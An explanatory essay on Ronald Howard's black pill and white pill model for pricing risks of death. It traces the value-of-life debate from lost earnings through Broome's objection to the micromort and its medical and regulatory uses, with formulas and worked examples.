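# Ronald Howard's black pill and white pill: the price of accepting and of avoiding a risk of death

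## How a risk of death was priced before 1980

In his 1980 paper "On Making Life and Death Decisions", the Stanford professor Ronald A. Howard asked how much a person would have to be paid to swallow a black pill that would kill them, instantly and painlessly, with a known probability. His example was a 1 in 10,000 chance of death for $1,000. He also asked the most a person would pay for a white pill that removes a risk of death they already face, such as the risk from an operation. Howard was a founder of decision analysis, the practice of working through hard choices with explicit probabilities and preferences. His model gives nearly the same price for both pills when the risk is small and very different prices when it is large. Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted the paper in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*.

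Economists had by then argued for more than a decade about the related question of what money value a government should put on the deaths that its roads, clinics and safety rules cause or prevent. Both discussions rely on a few ideas. Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, so a ticket with a 1 in 10 chance of $100 has an expected value of $10. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the person choosing. It need not rise in proportion to money, because a second $10,000 usually adds less than the first. In the standard theory, a consistent person picks the option with the highest expected utility. Someone who would rather have $45 for certain than a coin toss for $100 is risk-averse. An annuity turns a lump sum into an income for life. For example, a buyer might pay an insurer $100,000 and receive $6,000 a year until death.

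Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up to get something. A driver who would pay at most $300 for an airbag has a WTP of $300 for the safety it brings. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take to put up with something. If a builder won't work on high scaffolding for less than an extra $20 a week, that $20 is the builder's WTA for working there. Howard's white pill question is about WTP, and his black pill question is about WTA.

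### Lost earnings

Through the early 1970s most analysts valued a life at what the person would have earned. *Philosophical Origins of the Economic Valuation of Life* traces the principle back to William Petty in the seventeenth century and follows its use in health care up to the 1960s. In *The Value of Human Life*, a review of the economic models, Linnerooth (1979) writes that the calculation began as a way to work out how much life insurance to buy. Later users applied it to a different problem, measuring the benefit of safety programmes.

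Acton, in *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs*, calls the result the "livelihood" measure. For a person aged n it is

L = Σ Pᵢ Eᵢ / (1 + r)^(i − n), summed over every age i from n upwards,

where Pᵢ is the chance of being alive at age i, Eᵢ the earnings at that age and r the interest rate. Someone certain to earn $10,000 a year for thirty years comes out, at 5%, at about $161,000. (Howard's "economic life value", the price of an annuity that pays a person's yearly consumption for life, is a close relative.)

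Lost earnings are easy to look up in a table, and Acton thought that this explained much of the measure's popularity. Its implications are less appealing. It assigns no value to a programme that lengthens the lives of fatally ill children, because the children will never earn. It counts one worker on $10,000 as much as two on $5,000. In the American tables of the time, a white man in his fifties was valued above a white woman in her twenties. Acton had put some of these choices to 91 people, asking whom they would save if two badly injured patients reached an emergency ward that could treat only one. When the pair was a man and a woman, 53 people went by age alone. Between a man and a woman who were both thirty, 37 chose the man, 43 chose the woman, and 11 did not mind. The sample was small and the question hypothetical. The method's main fault, which is clear without a survey, is that it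 counts the output other people lose but leaves out the wish of the person at risk to go on living.

### What people would pay for a little more safety

In 1968 Thomas Schelling changed the question to what a reduction in risk is worth to the people who receive it. A safer road or a better hospital lowers a small risk for a great many people and rarely saves anyone the planners can name. Those people can be asked how much they value the reduction, and Schelling saw no reason why their answers should bear any particular relation to their future earnings. He knew that the public responds more strongly when the person to be saved is known. *Public Policy Toward Life Saving* (Gould and Thaler, 1980) quotes his example of a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation, for whom many strangers will send coins. He contrasts her with a sales tax that would prevent a few deaths by keeping a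 state's hospitals from decaying, for which few people will write a cheque.

Ezra Mishan incorporated the idea into cost-benefit analysis in 1971. Economists commonly judge a project by whether the gainers could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Mishan argued that, under this test, safety should be valued by what the change in risk is worth to each person who bears it.

The theory came from Michael Jones-Lee, in an article of 1974 and a book two years later. The bare version in Linnerooth's review shows how it works. Let P be the chance of surviving the present period, C the money a survivor will have to spend over a lifetime, and U(C) the utility of spending it. Money is useless to the dead, so expected utility is P × U(C). The rate at which the person will trade money for survival, leaving expected utility unchanged, is then

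U(C) / (P × U′(C)),

where U′(C) is the utility of one more dollar. The top line is what death would take away. The bottom line is what a dollar is worth, discounted by the chance of being there to spend it. Jones-Lee's own model is more general, with separate utilities of money for a person who lives and for one who dies and leaves it to heirs. For a risk of any given size he found WTP below WTA, with the two closing on a single rate as the size of the risk shrinks. The agreement of the two prices for small risks was therefore in the economic literature before Howard wrote.

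Economists use these individual rates to calculate the value of a statistical life (VSL), the figure that governments now use. In Gould and Thaler's example, a person would pay $500 to raise their chance of survival by 1 in 1,000. A thousand such people would together pay $500,000 for a project that does this for each of them, and the project should prevent one death among them, so the VSL is $500,000. In general, if each of n people pays C to remove a risk ε, they pay nC to prevent nε deaths, or C/ε per death. The VSL is based on payments for small reductions in risk, so it doesn't imply that any of the thousand would agree to die for $500,000, and few of them could raise that much to save their own lives.

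The rate also depends on how much danger a person is already in. Gould and Thaler imagine people who own $10 each and have the utility function ln(X + 1), and ask what they would pay to raise their chance of survival by 0.1. A person whose chance is already 0.9 would pay $2.35, one at 0.2 would pay $6.05, and one facing certain death would pay all $10. People in more danger would pay more because they are less likely to live to spend the money they keep. If one treatment could give this increase to either ten people at 0.2 or fifteen people at 0.7, the ten would pay $60.50 in total and the fifteen $42.75. Total WTP is therefore higher for treating the ten, although that saves one life on average and treating the fifteen saves one and a half.

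Theory had settled what to measure well before anyone could measure it reliably, and early estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) differed widely. Richard Thaler and Sherwin Rosen used the extra wages in dangerous jobs to estimate it at roughly $200,000 in 1967 dollars. Acton's questionnaire about emergency coronary care gave $28,000 to $43,000 per expected life saved. Jones-Lee arrived at about £3.1 million from the answers of 31 people, nearly all academics or researchers.

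### Broome's objection

In *Trying to Value a Life* (1978), John Broome, then at Birkbeck College in London, argued that the step from deaths to risks of death is illegitimate. He begins with the compensation test, in which each loser names the smallest sum that would make good the loss and each gainer names the most they would pay. If the gains are larger and the losers are actually paid, nobody ends up worse off. But if a project will kill someone at once, and that person can leave nothing to heirs, no finite sum would compensate them. The project's cost is then infinite, as is the cost of every other project that kills anybody, however much suffering it spares millions of others. Broome thought this conclusion plainly wrong, as Mishan had before him. Mishan avoided it by collecting the prices early, while each person still faces only a risk.

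Feldman (1997), in *Probabilistic Value of Life vs. Deterministic Value of Time*, calls the result the "Broome paradox" and illustrates it with a long tunnel. If the tunnel exposes 10,000 people to an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and each would accept $200 to bear it, the total compensation is $2 million and one death is likely. If the planners could learn that person's name and ask again, no amount of money would be enough.

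Broome supports the point with four cases. In the first, a computer has put the victims' names in a sealed box, and the project fails by an infinite margin if the box is opened but passes if it stays shut. In the second, the government wants to close the only treatment centre for a rare disease. Its laboratory knows who has the disease but has not told them, so they still sell their consent cheaply. In the third, one project will kill a single known person and another will kill a thousand unknown people, and the method ranks the second project higher. In the fourth, people treat a one in ten million chance of death as no chance at all and ask nothing for accepting it, so a country of fifty million could kill five of its people at random and record the cost as zero.

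In each case, Broome says, the low figure comes from ignorance. The government knows that someone will die and that no payment would satisfy that person. He holds that the correct valuation is the one made "ex post", when the effects are settled, whereas the "ex ante" figure prices only the expectations that the project creates. He infers that money is a poor measure of life, not that life has infinite value. Similarly, if no number of roses could make up for a day of rain, that would show only that roses are a poor measure of fine weather, not that fine weather is infinitely valuable. Money can measure more than roses can, but it still cannot measure the loss of a life. Broome concludes that cost-benefit analysis cannot judge projects that kill.

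Broome allows one exception, for those who believe that an analyst can add up people's welfare. They could ask how much money, taken from a person beforehand, would leave that person as badly off as death would, instead of asking how much would compensate the person for dying. That sum might be finite, though Broome saw no prospect of applying the idea. In Howard's terms, it is the price of a white pill that prevents an otherwise certain death, while the compensation that can never be enough is the price of a black pill certain to kill.

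The laboratory case is stronger than the sealed box case. In the laboratory case, the government withholds what it knows, which wrongs the patients on any theory of valuation. In the sealed box case, if everyone at risk knows about the box and nobody has looked inside, they all decide with the same information, and it is hard to say who has cheated whom.

### The replies of 1979

The *Journal of Public Economics* printed three replies in October 1979, with a rejoinder from Broome. James Buchanan and Roger Faith addressed the compensation test. Usher (1985), in *The Value of Life for Decision Making in the Public Sector*, quotes their answer that the only test of whether one project is better than another by this standard is the unanimous agreement, expressed or revealed, of everyone it affects. On that view, if all 10,000 people near the tunnel accept their $200 knowing the odds, the project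 has passed, and the death of one of them does not undo the agreement. Usher sided with them against Broome. Alan Williams contributed a two-page reply, *A note on 'trying to value a life'* (1979). Jones-Lee (1979) reused Broome's title, *Trying to value a life*, and added the subtitle "Why Broome does not sweep clean".

Unanimity is a good answer when someone has asked the people at risk and paid them. Road planners multiply an estimated value of a statistical life by the expected deaths and build without asking or paying anyone, so the agreement that is supposed to justify the figure never takes place. Unanimity also doesn't help when the victim's name is known from the start, because, as Broome had pointed out, the cost of that death is infinite under Mishan's method too.

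Adding up the sums raises a further difficulty, which Broome still pressed more than forty years later. Broome (2022), in *How to value a person's life*, argues that a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is exactly one ten-thousandth as bad as death. But the compensation a person asks for rises faster than the risk, because the person is less and less likely to be alive to enjoy the money. A hundred people who each face a 1 in 100 risk will therefore ask for more in total than a thousand who each face a 1 in 1,000 risk, though one death is expected in either case. Jones-Lee's considered answer, in a 1989 book, was that public projects seldom impose risks large enough for this to matter, and that respect for people's own attitudes to risk should take priority over consistency when the two conflict. The first point is persuasive, but the second is a political commitment that Broome does not share.

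### A person deciding for themselves

Howard's ethical premise was that nobody may impose a large risk on another person without consent. He was not deciding whether to approve a project, and he held that only the person at risk, or an agent they appoint, may properly use his method. In the discussion printed with the paper in Howard and Matheson's collection, M. E. Paté of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked how he would combine the figures of people of different ages and incomes. "That's precisely what I would not do," he replied. Broome's cases are much weaker against this use of the method, because the person who takes the money for a black pill also runs the risk, and no government has a list of who will die.

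Howard was less fair to the literature. Howard (1980) reproduces, in *The Theory and Application of Decision Analysis*, the abstract of his long report on the subject, where he complains that most approaches measure the value of a life to other people. That is true of methods based on lost earnings, but not of the work of Schelling, Mishan and Jones-Lee. None of them is in the 1980 paper's reference list, which has three entries, all by Howard, alone or with colleagues. He also says in the abstract that his model resolves a paradox, because in it a person can consistently refuse any sum to run a large enough risk and yet have only a finite sum to spend on avoiding certain death. Linnerooth had made nearly the same observation in a footnote in January 1979, and she credited Theodore Bergstrom with an earlier explanation of why people who would never sell their lives accept small risks for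 modest pay. But she also noted that the more realistic existing models, including Jones-Lee's, gave no way to derive actual figures. Howard's model gives a price in dollars for a risk of any size once a person has answered a few questions about their own circumstances and tastes.

Howard gave a talk, "Life and Death Decision Analysis", at a symposium in Berkeley in October 1978. In December 1979 his Stanford department issued a long report with the same title, supported by a United States defence research contract. His final account of that contract, dated 31 January 1980, lists the paper "On Making Life and Death Decisions" as in press. It appeared that year in *Societal Risk Assessment*, a volume that Richard Schwing and Walter Albers edited at the General Motors Research Laboratories. The 1979 report treats the black pill in a general form and also covers hazards that last for years and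 what a person might spend to save a friend. For the paper, Howard chose the simplest model he had used.

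## Howard's two pills and the model behind them

In the 1980 paper in Howard and Matheson's collection, Howard drew each offer as a decision tree, a diagram that forks at every choice and chance event. In the black pill's tree, a person with wealth W can refuse and go on to what Howard called the "future life lottery", everything uncertain ahead of them, including how long they will live. If they accept a payment of x, their wealth rises to W + x. With probability 1 − p they survive and enter the same lottery with more money. With probability p they die immediately and leave W + x in their estate. Howard ignored taxes and assumed that money left at death is worth nothing to the person who dies, though he accepted that people would differ on this and that a fuller model could include the estate.

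In the white pill's tree, the person already faces a hazard that will kill them with probability p. Without the pill, they live with probability 1 − p and keep all of W. If they buy it for x, they are sure to survive the hazard but enter the future life lottery with only W − x. The buyer therefore always survives with less money, whereas someone paid to take the black pill may die before spending the payment.

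### From a person's answers to a price

Howard's simplest model reduces a life to two quantities, how much a person consumes and how long they live. The analyst first asks how much they expect to consume in each future year, and then what constant yearly amount, on top of bare survival, they would find just as good. That amount is c, their constant annual consumption. Next come choices between different combinations of c and l, where l is the number of years they have left. For his example Howard assumed that the answers follow

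w = c (l/L)^η,

where L is the expected length of remaining life. He called w "worth" and measured it in dollars a year. It equals c for someone who lives exactly as long as expected, and it is zero for someone who dies today. The exponent η reflects how much the person cares about length of life. With η = 2, they would need about 2% more consumption to make up for a life 1% shorter.

A utility function then adds the person's attitude to risk:

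u = −exp(−w/ρ).

Here ρ is the risk tolerance, in dollars. Immediate death has zero worth and so a utility of −1. As worth grows, utility approaches 0 without reaching it. The analyst finds ρ by asking about gambles, since a person with this utility function is roughly indifferent between their present consumption and an even chance of consuming ρ more or ρ/2 less every year for life.

The last step turns a lump sum into yearly consumption. Howard assumed that the person spends any payment on an annuity, from a seller who agrees with them about their chances of survival, and that they can sell an annuity to raise the money for a white pill. Each dollar spent on an annuity buys ζ dollars a year.

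Let A be the person's present expected utility, E[u(w(c, l))], where E[ ] is the average over all the lengths of life they might have. The price of a black pill is the x that makes accepting exactly as good as refusing:

A = (1 − p) E[u(w(c + ζx, l))] − p.

The final −p is the probability of death times its utility of −1. For the white pill, the x that makes buying exactly as good as going without solves

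E[u(w(c − ζx, l))] = (1 − p) A − p.

### The base case

Howard's example is a 25-year-old American man who consumes $20,000 a year. His death rates come from a standard table for white men, which gives him an average of 46.2 more years to live. His η is 2 and his risk tolerance is $6,000, so he is roughly indifferent between keeping his $20,000 a year and taking an even chance of $17,000 or $26,000 a year for life. At an interest rate of 5%, a dollar buys him a life annuity of about 5.5 cents a year. An annuity paying his full $20,000 would therefore cost $363,000, which is his economic life value.

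For risks below about 1 in 100, the man's black pill price is close to $2.43 million times the probability of death. Howard called this rate the small-risk life value. For a 1 in 10,000 risk the man would want $243, so he should take the $1,000 in Howard's opening example. Above 1 in 100 the price rises faster than the risk, and it becomes infinite at a probability of 0.103, the man's maximum acceptable probability. He would therefore not play Russian roulette, which carries a 1 in 6 chance of death, for any amount of money.

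His white pill price starts at about the same level as his black pill price, at $243 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk, but then rises more slowly than the risk. Even to escape certain death he can pay only $363,000, because that takes all his consumption above bare survival. Howard also divided each price by its probability to get the value the man seems to put on his life at each level of risk. This value starts at $2.43 million for both pills, then rises without limit for black pills and falls to $363,000 for white pills.

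Howard tested how the small-risk life value responds to the inputs. It rises in proportion to consumption, from $1.215 million at $10,000 a year to $3.645 million at $30,000. It drops to $1.421 million at an interest rate of 10% and rises to $3.622 million at 2.5%, because at the lower rate a dollar buys a smaller annuity and the man needs more dollars for the same gain in consumption. The value falls modestly with age, from $2.671 million at 15 to $2.157 million at 35. The trade-off between consumption and years changes it little, from $2.541 million for η = 1 to $2.418 million for η = 3. In the consumption test, Howard kept risk tolerance at 30% of consumption, and he published no test in which risk tolerance changed by itself.

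### A version to check by hand

The uncertain length of life is what makes Howard's equations hard to solve without a computer. As a simplification, suppose the man knows that he will live exactly his expected 46.2 years if the pill or the hazard doesn't kill him. His worth is then $20,000 and the utility of his present life is −q, where q = exp(−20,000/6,000) = 0.0357. With ρ/ζ = $108,900, the two prices are

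WTA = 108,900 × ln[(1 − p)q / (q − p)]

WTP = 108,900 × ln[1 + p(1 − q)/q].

| Risk of death | Least he would accept for the black pill | Most he would pay for the white pill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $295 | $294 |
| 1 in 100 | $34,700 | $26,100 |
| 3 in 100 | $197,000 | $64,700 |
| 1 in 6 | no sum is enough | $186,000 |
| Certain death | no sum is enough | $363,000 |

For small risks, these prices are about a fifth higher than Howard's, and the maximum acceptable probability is 0.0357 instead of 0.103. This is because the man in the simplified version can't die young. In the full model, if he lives only half his expected span, his worth is $5,000 and his utility is −0.43, and possibilities like this lower his average utility to −0.103. He therefore has less to lose by dying and can accept a larger risk.

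Under Howard's formulas, the gap between the two prices grows with the risk. For small risks, the gap as a share of the price is roughly p/q, the risk divided by the largest risk the person would ever accept. This is 0.3% at 1 in 10,000, 3% at 1 in 1,000 and 28% at 1 in 100. The model therefore predicts the size of the gap at small risks, not just that the prices are nearly equal.

The same rule of thumb fits a later model without an annuity. In *Your Money or Your Life*, Smith and Keeney (2005) let a person save, borrow and revise their spending as they learn more about their income and health. Their example is Jack, a 30-year-old professor considering a risk of death ten years ahead. He would want $6,494 to accept a 1 in 1,000 risk and would pay $6,381 to avoid one, a gap of 1.8%. For a 1 in 100 risk, the figures are $71,001 and $59,498, a gap of about 18%. No payment would persuade Jack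 to accept a probability of death above 0.057, and dividing the two risks by 0.057 gives almost exactly those percentages. He would pay at most about $1.1 million to avoid any risk.

### Why the prices meet and then part

For a very small risk of death, the man in Howard's base case would demand the same sum to take the black pill as he would pay for the white pill, provided his utility curve is smooth at his present wealth. A dollar gained then adds as much utility as a dollar lost takes away. Death would lower his utility from −0.103 to −1, a loss of 0.897, so a risk of p lowers his expected utility by 0.897p. Dividing 0.897 by the utility of one more dollar gives the small-risk life value.

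The assumption that the curve is smooth may not hold for real people. Suppose it has a kink at present wealth, so that losing a dollar hurts twice as much as gaining one helps. The man who asks $243 to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk would then pay only about $120 to remove a risk of the same size, and his selling price would remain about twice his buying price however small the risk became. Only evidence on how people buy and sell can settle whether such a kink exists.

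At large risks the two prices would diverge even without a kink. As the price of the white pill rises, the man gives up consumption he values more with each further dollar, and he can't pay more than he owns. The payment he would require to take the black pill has no such limit. As it grows, each further dollar buys consumption he values less, and he collects only if he survives.

### Whether enough money would buy a large risk

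The price becomes infinite at p = 0.103 because the man's utility stays below 0 however rich he becomes. If he takes the black pill, he has a probability p of death, with utility −1, and a probability 1 − p of a life with utility at best just under 0. His expected utility is therefore at best just under −p. His present life has utility −0.103, so when p is larger than 0.103, no payment would be enough to make taking the pill as good as refusing it.

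If the utility function has no ceiling, however, some finite sum makes up for any risk short of certain death. One such function is ln(1 + c/1,000), which is zero at zero consumption, as utility is in death, and rises without limit. With the length of life certain again, the same man would play Russian roulette for about $320,000. He would accept a 99% chance of death for a number of dollars 137 digits long. Linnerooth drew a curve of this kind for the trade between wealth and survival. It approaches a zero chance of survival but never reaches it.

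Some ceiling is plausible, since it's hard to see what a second billion dollars would add to a person's life. But Howard's method finds the ceiling by extrapolating from a question about $17,000 and $26,000 a year, and the result is very sensitive to the answer. In the simplified version, doubling the risk tolerance from $6,000 to $12,000 raises the maximum acceptable probability of death from 0.036 to 0.19, and the man who refused to play Russian roulette at any price will now play for about $427,000. His small-risk life value falls from $2.9 million to $0.9 million. Halving the risk tolerance from $6,000 to $3,000 raises that value to about $43 million.

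Real people may well differ this much. In the discussion after his talk, Howard said that class exercises had produced small-risk values from $1 million to $50 million. Smith and Keeney also found that risk tolerance mattered a great deal. When they raised Jack's risk tolerance from $5,000 to $20,000 a year, the price he put on one more healthy year, allowing for what he could afford to consume, fell from $1.64 million to about $90,000. They concluded that analysts need to assess these preferences carefully. Their model can't confirm that a ceiling exists, because it uses the same exponential form as Howard's. On this evidence, the general shape of the black pill curve is more reliable than the exact probability at which the price becomes infinite.

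The formula for worth can also give implausible results at the extremes. In *On Fates Comparable to Death* (1984), also in Howard and Matheson's collection, Howard extended the model to disabilities. He measured each disability by the fraction of a person's remaining years that, lived in good health, the person would find just as good as living all of them with the disability. Under the model, the man in the base case would accept the certainty of a disability as bad as losing nine-tenths of his remaining life for about $35.9 million, but would not accept an 11% chance of death for any sum. It is hard to imagine one person giving both answers. The formula produces them because it allows enough consumption to make up for the loss of almost all of a person's remaining years, but not all of them. Howard conceded that the formula may not suit cases where little life remains.

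### The charge of absurdity

A man may accept $243 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death and still refuse to die for $2.43 million. In the 1984 paper, Howard used the term "incremental fallacy" for the belief that a person who takes small risks for pay must also have a price for being killed. Because hardly anyone would die for money, he argued, this belief can make it seem absurd to put a money value on life.

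He was right that no payment makes up for certain death, and this holds even without the ceiling on utility. It is also true in Linnerooth's model, because the dead can't spend the money. But the result assumes that people place no value on the estate they leave. Some parents might agree to die if it made their children rich, so a model that included bequests could give even certain death a price.

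Howard's answer does less to meet Broome's objection that compensation rises faster than the risk. In Howard's model, the loss in utility is proportional to the risk (0.897 times the probability of death), but the prices are not. In the simplified version, the man asks nearly six times as much to accept a 3 in 100 risk as a 1 in 100 risk.

Broome had allowed that losing some finite sum of money might be as bad for a person as death. In the model, that sum is $363,000 for the man, but this is just everything he has to give. It would be twice as large for a man who consumed $40,000 a year and had a correspondingly larger risk tolerance, although death would reduce his utility by the same 0.897.

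## The micromort in use and under criticism

Howard's full model is too much work for a decision about a ladder or a car. But a person needs only one number for such decisions, because the model's price for a small risk is almost proportional to the size of the risk. In the 1980 paper in Howard and Matheson's collection, Howard expressed that number per micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. The man in his base case has a small-risk life value of $2.43 million, so his price is $2.43 per micromort.

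The micromort doesn't change the mathematics, but in 1984 Howard explained that he preferred it because even a small-risk life value could tempt people to think that a person would die for that sum. He admitted that the change was cosmetic, but "we should remember the size of the cosmetic industry". He advised people to use a single price per micromort up to about 1,000 micromorts, a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, and the full model for larger risks, which he thought were mainly medical, such as operations. The 1,000-micromort limit is cautious for the base-case man, whose prices stay nearly proportional to the risk up to about 10,000 micromorts.

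### Ordinary hazards

Howard applied the man's price to American accident statistics for 1966. Motor vehicles killed 53,041 people that year, which is about 270 micromorts per person. At $2.43 per micromort, the man would pay $656 a year to eliminate that risk. He would pay $243 to eliminate the 100 micromorts from falls, and less than $500 to eliminate the risk from all other accidents. Spending $1,000 a year to avoid every motor accident would therefore cost him more than it was worth to him.

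These figures are only as accurate as the probabilities behind them. E. V. Anderson, who was in the audience when Howard presented the paper, pointed out that about 90% of deaths from falls are among people aged 65 and over. Howard agreed that a young man should use the risk he believes applies to him.

For hazards that last for years, Howard recalculated the man's chance of dying at every later age. An extra 250 micromorts in each remaining year, roughly the risk from cars, shortens his life expectancy by 0.3 years. He would want $13,000 at once to accept it, or $700 a year for life. Doubling his chance of death in every year, which some people considered equivalent to heavy smoking, shortens his life expectancy by 7.8 years. He would want $212,000 at once to accept that, or $12,400 a year for life.

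F. E. Burke of the University of Waterloo could not reconcile these figures. The man asks about $43,000 per lost year of life expectancy in the first case and $27,000 in the second. Howard replied that the payment need not be proportional to life expectancy, because the hazard changes the whole distribution of possible lifetimes. Timing probably explains much of the difference. The extra 250 micromorts apply equally at every age, but doubling the hazard adds deaths mostly in old age. Howard's utility function gives less weight to a year lost late in a long life than to a year lost to an early death.

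### Consent and the sale of risk

The 1980 paper turns Howard's rule against imposing large risks without consent into a legal scheme. A court would multiply the probability of death by the small-risk life value of the person at risk. If the result was below 10 cents, the court would ignore the complaint. If it was above $10, the court could forbid the activity until whoever was causing the risk reduced it or bought the person's consent. In between, the activity could continue if insurance would pay the small-risk life value to the estate of anyone it killed. For the base-case man, the two thresholds are about 0.04 and 4 micromorts. People's past conduct would have to support the price they claimed, so a circus performer who took large risks for pay could not claim that no sum would make up for much smaller ones.

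A company planning a hazardous plant could buy options from the residents of several areas. In Howard's example, it pays someone $10 for a one-year option to impose 100 micromorts a year on them in return for $100 a year. If some residents refuse to sell, the company can try another area. The base-case man would refuse, since his price for 100 micromorts is $243. Howard expected this market to steer plants towards remote places and communities more willing to accept risk for money. In his model, a person's price for a micromort rises with their consumption, so many of those communities would be poor.

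The scheme does not deal with a large risk made up of tiny risks imposed by many people. The man's risk from motor vehicles is worth $656 a year, far above the $10 threshold. But if a million drivers were equally responsible for it, each driver's share would be less than a tenth of a cent, and no court would act. J. H. Wiggins, a consultant, objected in the printed discussion that all of society imposes serious risks on others all the time. Howard answered that many people do, but that he would not do so intentionally or encourage it. He was describing his own conduct and did not address what the law should do about traffic.

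A. S. Curran, the health commissioner of Westchester County, had to ask taxpayers for money to keep trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent, out of wells. Curran thought that public officials sometimes have to take responsibility for such decisions. Howard disliked officials doing so on behalf of people who had not asked them to. When another speaker brought up Typhoid Mary, the cook who spread typhoid, Howard said that restaurants would have their workers examined to protect their reputations. This answer works best when customers can tell who harmed them and go elsewhere. A family with solvent in its well may be unable to do either, although Howard's injunctions would help if the family could identify the polluter.

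Howard refused to combine the values of different people because he feared that people who set a value on the lives of others could make it as low as they liked. He made one exception, for groups like a flying club, whose three or four members could agree on a value to use in choosing an aeroplane. For products, he suggested that manufacturers display the life value used in the design, so that a buyer could choose between a car designed at $1 million and a safer one designed at a higher figure. When asked, he said the same idea applied to highways. But drivers on one road all get the same guardrails, so somebody has to choose a single figure for them. The values in Howard's class exercises differed fifty-fold, so any single figure would be far from what many drivers would choose.

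Some of Howard's colleagues used the unit without this ethical rule. In "On Being Environmentally Decisive", in the same collection, P. A. Owen and S. B. Engle describe a fictional company, based on a real case, that must decide whether to replace asbestos insulation in a plant with 2,000 workers. They conclude that replacement is justified if the company is willing to spend at least $5 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of a worker's death. The company sets this amount without asking the workers for their own price.

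### Injuries and medical choices

Howard's 1984 extension to disability also prices small risks of injury. The base-case man would want 93 cents to accept a one-in-a-million chance of a disability as bad as losing half his remaining years. If the disability is as bad as losing nine-tenths of them, he would want $2.33, almost the price of a micromort. The prices of different small risks can be added. Howard's example is an activity with 50 chances in a million of death, 250 of losing a leg and 700 of losing a finger. The man would want $121.50 for the risk of death, $424 for the leg and $60.90 for the finger, or $606 in all, about four-fifths of it for the injuries.

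Medical decisions often involve much larger risks. Under the model, if the man had a disability as bad as losing half his remaining years, he would pay up to $272,000 for a safe cure. He would also accept a 38% chance of death from a free operation that would otherwise cure him. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 72 cents per micromort, less than a third of his price for small risks.

Others have attributed to Howard a shortcut that applies the same division to a milder problem, though it appears in neither the 1980 nor the 1984 paper. The person imagines having a fatal disease with a free and certain cure that causes a day of extreme pain. They state the most they would pay for a painless cure, say $50,000, and then the largest chance of death they would accept from a free painless cure, say 0.5%. The payment and the risk are each as bad as the pain, so they should be equally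 bad. Dividing $50,000 by 0.005 gives $10 million, or $10 per micromort.

This method is attractive because it needs no formula for the value of consumption or length of life. A 0.5% risk is five times Howard's limit, but in the simplified version of his model, with a known length of life, the method would give a price only about 6% too low. The harder problem is that people may not be able to say reliably that they would accept a 0.5% chance of death but not a 1% chance.

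Howard's 1989 article *Microrisks for Medical Decision Analysis* argued for a convenient scale for the small risks patients face. By then David Heckerman was already using micromorts in Pathfinder, a computer program that helps pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes. As Heckerman (1991) explains in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, he needed one scale for mistakes as different as unnecessary antibiotics and a missed cancer. He asked the project's expert pathologist to imagine being the patient. For serious mistakes, the expert gave the chance of immediate, painless death he would accept to escape the situation and be healthy. For minor ones, he gave a sum of money, which Heckerman converted at $20 per micromort, so $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics became 5 micromorts. An improved version of the program took about 40 extra hours to build, and on this scale its better diagnoses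 were worth about $6,000 per case to the patient.

Heckerman obtained the $20 price by asking what the expert would pay to avoid risks of death between 1 in 20 and 1 in 1,000. His older paper *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, which went online in 2013, describes the same range of risks but gives a price of $10. In both accounts, the expert's answers were proportional to the risk to within a factor of 2.

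Almost all of this range is above Howard's limit. A 1 in 20 risk is 50,000 micromorts, and at $20 each the expert would have to pay $1 million to avoid it. In the simplified version of Howard's model, the buying price per micromort falls by about a third between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20. Answers that vary by a factor of 2 are too imprecise to show whether the expert's price fell this way or stayed constant. Heckerman had asked only about buying, but he also concluded from Howard's theory that the expert should be willing to sell risks at $20 per micromort.

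### Changes in income and existing danger

Howard's 1,000-micromort limit also holds in Smith and Keeney's model, which replaces his annuity with saving and borrowing. Jack, the young professor in their example, has a price of $6.435 per micromort for a risk ten years ahead. At 1,000 micromorts, this price is within 1% of both his exact buying and selling prices. At 10,000 micromorts, it is about 8% above the buying price and 9% below the selling price.

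Jack's price is much less stable over time. At 30, he values an immediate risk at $8.26 per micromort. At 40, he either gets tenure and a salary of $70,000, which raises his price to $16.70, or has to take a job at $50,000, which lowers it to $5.02. A 40% higher salary thus more than triples his price. Howard had said in the discussion that a person's life value should change with their circumstances, but that sudden changes would be unusual. The disagreement arises partly because Smith and Keeney kept risk tolerance fixed as income changed, whereas Howard raised it in proportion to consumption, so his price rose only in proportion. On either assumption, someone who uses a micromort price should recalculate it after a large change in income.

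As Gould and Thaler's example showed, the price also depends on the danger a person already faces. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, call this the "dead-anyway" effect and describe an opposing "high-payment" effect. Someone who faces a large risk alone has to pay a large sum to reduce it, and each further dollar is harder to spare.

In their example, the utility of wealth w is 10 + 5 ln(w) for a living person and ln(w) for a dead one, and w is 50. For a very small reduction in risk, these functions imply a price per unit of probability of 256 for a person in no danger, 427 for one with an even chance of dying and 916 for one with a 90% chance. Ordinary accidents, at about 580 micromorts a year, make almost no difference to the price, but a gravely ill patient could reasonably pay several times as much per micromort as a healthy person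 with the same wealth and tastes. Howard's limit on the size of the risk being priced is therefore not enough, because the person's other risks of death must be small too. Howard noted in 1984 that the price should rise as someone takes on more risk.

Pratt and Zeckhauser argue that a government spending everyone's money should correct for the dead-anyway effect. They ask what people would agree to before learning how rich they would be or how much danger they would face. They conclude that the government should multiply each person's WTP by the utility that person can expect from one more dollar. In the example, this turns 256, 427 and 916 all into 25.6. Among people with equal wealth, the government would then spend where it saves the most lives. Reducing a rich person's risk would still count for more than reducing a poor person's, because Pratt and Zeckhauser assume that wealth makes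 life better, but the difference would be smaller than without the correction.

### The official figure in 2026

Government agencies generally use a simpler method. The US Department of Transportation sets its VSL at $14.2 million, or $14.20 per micromort, for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. According to its *Departmental guidance* (2021), the figure is based on what people are willing to pay to avoid risks of death, as Howard's white pill price is. But it describes a population, and the department applies it to travellers whose own prices may be very different.

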